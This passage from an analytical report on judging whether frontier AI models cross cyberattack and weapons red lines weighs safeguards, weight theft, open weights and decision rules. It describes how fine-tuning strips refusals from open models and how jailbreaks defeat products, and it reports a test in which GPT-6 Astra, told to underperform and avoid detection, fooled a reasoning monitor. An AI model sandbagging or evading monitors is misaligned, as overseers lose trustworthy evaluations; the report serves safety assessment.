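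The scorer should also avoid averaging the two possible outcomes. In the earlier example, the unmitigated model completed 80 of 100 dangerous tasks and the product completed 2. With a 49% chance of theft, the average is about 40, but the state will have either the stolen model, which scores 80, or the product, which scores 2 without a jailbreak. The scorer should instead record "80, with an estimated 49% chance", which can then go into the combined verdict.

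For the weapons line, the scorer also has to choose an uplift test that fits the attacker. A state that can steal weights probably has trained biologists already, so a test with novices is weak evidence of what it would gain. Tests of help for experts, like those Anthropic uses for novel weapons, are more relevant. Tests with novices are more relevant to a novice attacker, but a novice has almost no chance of stealing the weights, so the estimate for novices can leave out the unmitigated score. If a thief published the weights, however, anyone could use the model without its product safeguards, and the unmitigated score would count for novices too.

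## Models whose weights are published

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. As with a stolen copy, the download doesn't include the safeguards that run on the developer's servers, and users can alter any other safeguards. A scorer should therefore judge the most dangerous version that a capable user could make from the download, which may be very different from the version the developer released.

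### Why the altered version counts

Bowen and colleagues had already removed most of Llama 3's refusals without hurting its test scores. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did the same with the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and brought refusals close to zero (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes little computing power compared with building one. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred training steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing ones. In the paper's own experiments on a small model, 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. A large model would take more computing power, but many users won't have to do the work themselves, because others have already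 published versions of several open models with the refusals removed.

Test results for the released version of a model can be misleading. One of OpenAI's biology tests has long-answer questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored higher than the experts.

Government testers have mostly worked with released versions. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US centre CAISI downloaded a leading Chinese open-weight model and ran it with its trained refusals in place. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building exploits.

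Refusals therefore had little effect on the cyber scores. They matter more in biology, where CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, but CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how willing the model is to answer but not whether it crosses the weapons line.

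### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers should try the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. Wallace and colleagues did this before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system to simulate this attacker.

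They removed the model's refusals and trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and the cybersecurity version to solve 264 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests. They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, using a helpful-only copy of o3 for biology.

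The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on a further set of tests from SecureBio. The retrained model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss.

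Retraining gpt-oss made little difference to its cybersecurity performance. The small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The released gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

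OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. For biology, that conclusion depends heavily on o3's rating. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included o3, gives it only limited support.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang gave feedback on the study, but Wallace and colleagues don't report what these reviewers questioned. They do list weaknesses in their own work. Their training data was limited and included no unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic, so a better-equipped attacker might get better results from gpt-oss. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

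OpenAI's test is also limited because it could use only the methods of 2025, while people who downloaded gpt-oss can keep applying better ones. A "below High" result for a published model should therefore include the date of the test. Even so, the design is much better than counting refusals, and a scorer can reasonably ask other developers for the same kind of evidence before they publish weights.

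### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Suppressed knowledge is still in the model's weights, so retraining easily brings it back. The main alternative to suppression is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This protection would remain in a published or stolen copy.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier late in training to keep some harmless documents that the keyword filter would have removed. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

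The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. On one version of the biology test, they did no better than guessing.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The models were substantially resistant, withstanding more than 10 times as much retraining as the best earlier methods.

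O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a modest amount, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. Suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The retraining set had 24,453 documents, and its creators spent more than $200,000 on it and the related tests. Material on actual weapons would be harder to collect, which could stop a novice or small group, but a state weapons programme may already have the documents and experts.

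Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model's extra help may be limited. But a novice may find the right paper and still need a model to explain it.

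The researchers largely blocked this route by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics internally. But every defence they tested failed when they both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage.

These results come from small models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well filtering would work on a leading model. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Yet in the gpt-oss study, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly, so the two results are compatible. But a developer's statement that it filtered the data is not enough without a test of the model's remaining knowledge.

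Filtering is probably less useful against cyberattacks, because exploiting software takes the same skills as writing and fixing it. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to its GLM-5.2, and described the new model's cyber abilities as "emergent". According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model for both versions and attributed every gain to later training. If that's right, a developer could filter the base model's training data and still end up with a dangerous model.

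### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards are useful. Once an open model can do the same dangerous things, an attacker no longer needs to jailbreak the closed one. Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open models by checking how long ago a closed model reached an open model's score.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models using an index that combines many tests of general ability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google DeepMind's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

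The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in general. AISI has since published its own cyber test results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer cyber estimate based on GLM-5.3.

| Source and date | What it compared | Estimated lag |
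|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then shortened, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have grown again.

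The choice of test can also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have leaked into the training data. AISI, by contrast, made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Four to seven months is a sensible working range for the lag in cyber ability, but AISI warns against applying its result to other fields, so the lag for help with biological or chemical weapons remains unknown.

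The open model Kimi K3 has already done some of what put Claude Mythos 5 close to the cyberattack line. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of 10 attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. It never gained the ability to run any code it chose on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

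The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5, so Kimi K3 also gets the entry "crossing possible but not shown", though on weaker evidence. TechInformed reports that the developer, Moonshot, has since released the weights. The entry for Kimi K3 therefore applies to a model that anyone with enough hardware can run, whereas Anthropic still controls who can use Mythos 5. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the hardware is an obstacle for a novice, but much less of one for a criminal group that can rent or steal server time.

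### How much time Astra's safeguards buy

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If an open model takes four to seven months to match its cyber ability, it will do so between 3 January and 3 April 2027. Astra's safeguards would keep its most dangerous cyber abilities out of general reach until then.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The lag stays the same.** AISI says its result can't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Astra came later, and may take longer to match.
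- **Similar scores mean similar danger.** Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network than on exploits, so an open model might match Astra's average score while remaining worse at finding and exploiting unknown flaws.
- **Somebody publishes the weights.** A developer that catches up may decide to keep its model closed. Alibaba already offers some of its Qwen models only through an API.
- **Astra's own protection holds.** A good jailbreak or a theft of the weights could end the protection much sooner.

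A scorer should therefore give a favourable verdict on Astra's safeguards a review date, and January 2027 would be the cautious choice.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. But the fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A few months of warning will help little if organisations take weeks to install an update.

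### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The usual defence of publishing weights is that a new model adds little risk when attackers can already download one nearly as good. In assessing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues emphasised this marginal risk more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have few meaningful ways to intervene once the model was out. They judged the marginal risk to be small, and their results contributed to the decision to publish.

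Publishing weights has substantial benefits. AISI points out that organisations can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research needs direct access to weights. Open models can also be cheap to run, for attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

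Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware group, which can change its tactics in a week.

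Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that open models can help a skilled defender, but it doesn't show that defenders as a whole gain more than attackers. Unlike a hospital, Hugging Face has unusual expertise in running AI models and a business built on sharing them. The Firefox exploits support Papadatos's point about speed.

Many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and the best open model scores 62. If each new release adds 3 points, the sixth reaches 80. Yet each developer can truthfully claim to have added only 3 points, using the previous release as the baseline. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this, and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

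A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021, would avoid the problem by counting all 18 points, not just the last three.

The marginal-risk argument is stronger for a developer that is catching up than for one in the lead. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so Z.ai could not point to an equal model that anyone could already download. A leading open developer could compare its model with closed ones, but that assumes attackers can already get the closed models' full ability. Wallace and colleagues made a similar assumption when they used the helpful-only o3 to represent what an attacker might achieve through jailbreaks. If the closed models' safeguards work, the comparison understates the risk of publication.

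Marginal risk can still help a regulator decide where to act, because blocking the tenth equally dangerous model would achieve much less than blocking the first. The first also most needs testing in its altered form before release, since nobody can recall it afterwards. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models doesn't cover open models so far, so that testing is left largely to the developers who want to publish them.

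## Combining the evidence into a verdict

By this point a scorer has results for the unmitigated model, results for the safeguarded product, and estimates of how attackers might get round the safeguards. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed a simple way to combine the two sets of test results. They asked whether a model has dangerous abilities without safeguards and whether the product refuses dangerous requests, and gave separate advice for each of the four combinations of answers.

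| | Product refuses dangerous requests | Product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to offer through an API or to publish | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous abilities** | May be safe through a restricted API; keep the weights private and guard them | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

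### One chemistry test, two limits

Bowen and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have long since replaced all four models, so the results are out of date, but they show how much a verdict can depend on where someone sets the limit.

The researchers had no access to the unmitigated models, so they used WMDP-Chem, the set of about 400 multiple-choice questions that they also gave to their retrained Llama models. The questions cover knowledge relevant to chemical weapons but look harmless enough that products almost never refuse them, so a product's score can stand in for the unmitigated model's. To measure refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe, and checked how often each product complied.

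| Model | Chemistry score | Complied with dangerous requests | Dangerous with a 60% limit? | Dangerous with an 80% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | No | No |

Under the 60% limit, GPT-4o should not have been on sale, and OpenAI needed to guard o1's weights closely. Under the 80% limit, all four models might have been fit for release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals were only a warning about its successors. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary that Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues published in July 2025, called the 60% limit arbitrary and said it did not come from a formal risk assessment.

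The chemistry score is also a weak substitute for testing the unmitigated model. It is a lower bound, because better prompts or tools might raise it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only five points below the stricter limit. Like other written tests, the chemistry test can also overstate the danger.

A model's scores on the two kinds of question can differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B got 64% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 15% of the open ones, even after retraining cut its refusals on them to 8%. Bowen and colleagues trusted the multiple-choice figure more, because the AI system that marked the open answers gave some inconsistent results. If they were right to do so, Llama 3.1 70B would also have counted as dangerous under the 60% limit, after Meta had already published its weights.

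Inferring ability from a score also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on the wider WMDP collection, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which would move it from above an 80% limit to well below it. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The test doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably, so a score just under a limit is poor evidence of safety.

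### Three decision rules

A scorer can turn the evidence into a verdict in three ways:

- **The ability rule** scores the unmitigated model. If that model has the dangerous ability, it has crossed the line.
- **The product rule** scores the safeguarded product while determined people attack it.
- **The two-part rule** reports both results and gives each its own consequences. The result for the unmitigated model decides how strictly the developer must guard the weights, whether it may publish them and whether it may continue training. The result for the product decides whether customers may use it.

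Bowen and colleagues' four combinations lead naturally to the two-part rule. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly proposes testing a model's capabilities to decide whether it needs safeguards, and attacking those safeguards to decide whether they are sufficient. Bowen and colleagues noted that the second draft of the EU code of practice asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

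Unlike the second score in OpenAI's 2023 framework, the product's result under the two-part rule should come from attempts to defeat its safeguards.

### The chance of reaching the unmitigated model

A scorer can combine the routes around the safeguards into one estimate for a particular attacker. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the attacker finds a jailbreak that makes the product about as capable as the unmitigated model. Let *p*₂ be the chance that the attacker gets stolen weights, and *p*₃ the chance that the attacker uses the model inside the developer. All three have to cover the same period, such as a year. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

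1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

With invented chances of 5%, 3% and 2%, this gives:

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.097

The attacker has about a 9.7% chance of reaching the unmitigated model. This is slightly less than the 10% sum of the three routes' chances, because the sum double-counts cases in which more than one route works. Publishing the weights adds a route that always works, so the attacker's chance becomes 100% however good the other protection is.

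The result differs greatly between attackers. The chances below are again invented, apart from the totals, which follow from them.

| Attacker | Jailbreak | Stolen weights | Use inside the developer | Any route | Any route if nobody could jailbreak the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| State | 50% | 20% | 10% | 64% | 28% |

A perfect filter would remove almost all of the novice's chance but would leave the state with a 28% chance. To reduce the state's chance, the developer would have to improve its security and its control over staff.

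The routes are rarely independent. If we don't assume independence, the total could be anywhere from the largest single chance to the sum of all three, which is 5% to 10% in the first example and 50% to 80% for the state. The total is near the low end of the range if the routes tend to succeed together, for instance because one stolen employee account gives access to both the weights and the internal model.

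It is higher if attackers switch routes after a failure. A state that can't find a jailbreak may put more effort into theft. Suppose that raises its chance of stealing the weights from 20% to 35%, and that a second failure raises its chance of recruiting an employee from 10% to 15%. The total becomes:

1 − 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

One attacker's success can also help others. If there is a 2% chance that a thief publishes the weights, the novice's total chance of success rises from 5.2% to about 7.1%. Jailbreaks can spread as well. If 20 groups of novices each have an independent 5.2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. If they all depend on the same jailbreak becoming public, that chance falls to about 5%, but if one group succeeds, all 20 do. The average is the same in both cases, so a scorer who reports only the average would miss the difference.

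These totals cover only the chance of access. The attacker must still want to cause harm, get any materials needed and carry out the plan. The inputs are also guesses. If each of the three original inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the 9.7% could be anywhere from about 3% to 27%.

### Capability limits and risk limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how far such estimates can be relied on. It compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Under a risk threshold, a developer might have to show that its model raises the chance of a cyberattack causing a given loss by no more than a set number of percentage points. The ability rule uses a capability threshold, while the product rule is closer to a risk threshold because it accounts for who can get dangerous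 help.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they apply directly to harm. A capability threshold that doesn't account for the likelihood of harm can be too strict if malicious people cannot get the model or society has good defences. In practice, however, there is little data from past incidents with which to estimate risk. Developers know most about what their models can do, but governments know more about possible attackers. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low risk estimate.

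They recommend agreeing on an acceptable risk first, using it to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. This is sound advice for the combined probability too. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody could apply a limit like that to an estimate that might be 3% or 27%, but the estimate can still show whether better filters or better security would help more.

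Any limit a regulator sets should apply to the combined risk from jailbreaks, theft and internal use. With separate limits, a developer could pass each one while the total risk was far higher than anyone intended. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

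Koessler and colleagues also suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, which makes it harder to steer the total towards a convenient result. For the routes here, jailbreak testers could estimate the first chance and security specialists the other two, without any of them knowing what total would block the release.

### Objections to the ability rule

The ability rule doesn't count safeguards, so it is a bad basis for deciding on release. This objection is much weaker when the decision is about security or publication, where a filter doesn't help.

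A model may also stay over the line for good, and its successors will usually have the same abilities. Once every leading model has crossed the line, the rule no longer helps distinguish careful releases from reckless ones. A permanent result is reasonable for security, because the weights would still be dangerous if stolen or leaked.

A developer could in theory bring a model back below the red line by removing the ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a demanding standard for this: restoring the ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Researchers dispute whether any current method truly removes knowledge from a trained model, so few developers could use this option today.

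The remaining objection is that the ability rule counts abilities that defenders need. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. This is a strong argument against banning such models outright, because attack and defence draw on the same skills. It is weaker for weapons because, although vaccine researchers need some of the same biology, few defenders need a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The argument also supports only controlled access, not publishing the weights or guarding them loosely.

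### Objections to the product rule

A new jailbreak can overturn a favourable verdict on a product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares preventing jailbreaks to protecting image classifiers from deliberately misleading inputs, the subject of more than 9,000 papers. After a decade of this work, an attacker with full access to a classifier can still fool it easily. People attacking a commercial chatbot don't have full access, so their task is harder, but there is little reason from this record to expect a product that nobody can jailbreak.

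Dating each verdict and repeating the tests makes this objection less serious, but doesn't prevent harm between the discovery of a new jailbreak and the next test. The evidence is also a stronger basis for blocking a release than for approving one. Timm and colleagues designed FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards around this difference. A product that fails the standard lacks defences that other developers already use, but passing doesn't establish that a product is secure.

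Timing is a bigger problem for the product rule. During training, a developer can apply it only by relying on a forecast, and the widest testing comes only after release, when the public starts trying to break the product. With capability tests, a developer can set a warning level some distance below the real threshold, which leaves time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches that threshold.

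The product rule also doesn't account for theft. A model with perfect filters but poorly protected weights would pass, even though a state might steal a copy within the year.

### Objections to the two-part rule

Bowen and colleagues argued that testing both the unmitigated model and the product's refusals helps a developer plan, even if one test seems unnecessary because the developer has already proved that the unmitigated model can't do anything dangerous or that the product reliably refuses. Today's refusals are practice for more capable models, and knowing the worst case is useful if the safeguards fail. A stronger reason to test the unmitigated model is that good refusals don't show it would be safe if its weights were stolen. Only a convincing finding that the unmitigated model is harmless could cover both decisions.

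A developer with two results can also advertise whichever one looks better. Setting the consequences of each result before testing limits this, because the developer then can't use a good result for the product to relax the security required by the result for the model without safeguards.

The hardest objection to the two-part rule is that it doesn't give a single answer to whether a model has crossed a red line. A scorer who needs one has to return to the wording of the red lines, which favours the result without safeguards for cyberattacks, and the product's result together with the chance of getting round its safeguards for weapons. The two-part rule is still the best of the three for practical decisions, because it bases each decision on the version of the model that the decision affects.

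### Four models under the three rules

The table applies the rules to three closed models and Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. "Gap" means the evidence discussed so far doesn't support an entry.

| Model | Ability rule | Product rule | Two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber: probably crossed. Weapons: crossing possible but not shown | No crossing shown on either line. Gap: not in FAR.AI's tests | Strictest security, no publication, further training only under those controls. Release depends on attacks on the full product |
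| Claude Fable 5 | Both lines: crossing possible but not shown | No crossing shown on either line. Gap: whether a jailbreak could last through a long attack | Strong security and no publication, as a precaution. Release defensible while monitoring and retesting continue |
| Grok 4.5 | Gap on both lines: ability without safeguards | Chemical, radiological and nuclear: same as the unmitigated model, so unknown. Biology: no universal jailbreak found. Cyber: gap for attacks using tools | Test the unmitigated model. Until then, neither publication nor release is shown to be safe |
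| Kimi K3 | Cyber: crossing possible but not shown. Weapons: gap | Same as the ability rule, because users can remove its refusals | The main decision was whether to publish, and nobody can reverse it |

Astra shows why the choice of rule matters. On the same facts, it gets its worst result for cyberattacks under the ability rule and a much better one under the product rule. OpenAI already applies some of the consequences in the last column, such as encrypting saved copies of Astra.

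There is less evidence about Astra's finished product. The jailbreak tests in its system card cover the model without the product's other safeguards, and Timm and colleagues finished their comparison before Astra came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, in which FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreaks. That is encouraging, but it can't replace an independent attempt to jailbreak Astra with every safeguard on.

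For Fable 5, the product rule is more reassuring than the ability rule. Anthropic found that the underlying model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A small improvement in testing methods could therefore change the ability result without any change to the product.

The evidence on Grok 4.5 has the opposite gap. FAR.AI showed how to get past its safeguards but not what a user could do afterwards, and the burden of proof on that question is on the developer. Timm and colleagues add that people refused by one product can move to another, so good safeguards on Fable 5 wouldn't make up for a dangerous Grok.

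Kimi K3's weaker cyber results don't make it the least worrying model, because its developer can no longer restrict who uses it. If later testers find a better way to draw out its abilities, every existing copy will be as dangerous as the new results show.

### What a published verdict must state

A reader should be able to check a verdict without guessing what the scorer meant. It should state:

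- **The line and the rule.** Give the wording of the red line, the baseline for uplift or the amount of harm that counts as serious, and the decision rule.
- **The version and date.** Name the model, the access tier and the safeguards that were on for each result. Anthropic does part of this by noting whether a result belongs to Mythos 5 or Fable 5.
- **The evidence of ability.** Say whether testers used a helpful-only version, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked for refusals and deliberate underperformance.
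- **The evidence on safeguards.** Report the number and kind of attacks, the cut-off for success, and whether the attackers could adapt to the product's replies.
- **The routes around the safeguards.** Give a range for each attacker and period, and explain how the estimates depend on one another.
- **The gaps.** Separate "tested and not found" from "not tested", and "treated as dangerous" from "shown to be dangerous".
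- **The consequences and review date.** Say what the developer must do, who made the decision, and what new result would change it.

A short verdict on GPT-6 Astra and the cyberattack line, under the two-part rule, could read as follows:

> This verdict covers GPT-6 Astra as of September 2026 and counts a loss of $1 billion or more as serious. The model without safeguards probably crosses the cyberattack red line, though this is inferred from working exploits against hardened software and not from a complete attack. The default product has not been shown to cross the line, but it has not been shown to be safe either, because the evidence includes no independent adaptive attacks on the full product. The trusted-access tier should be judged separately, since its users get more of the model's cyber ability. The chance of theft by a state is not estimated because the developer's security level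 is unverified. The developer should keep the weights private under the strictest security and continue training only under the same controls. Wider release should depend on the missing tests. The verdict should be reviewed by January 2027, or sooner if someone reports a universal jailbreak, a theft or an open-weight model with similar abilities.
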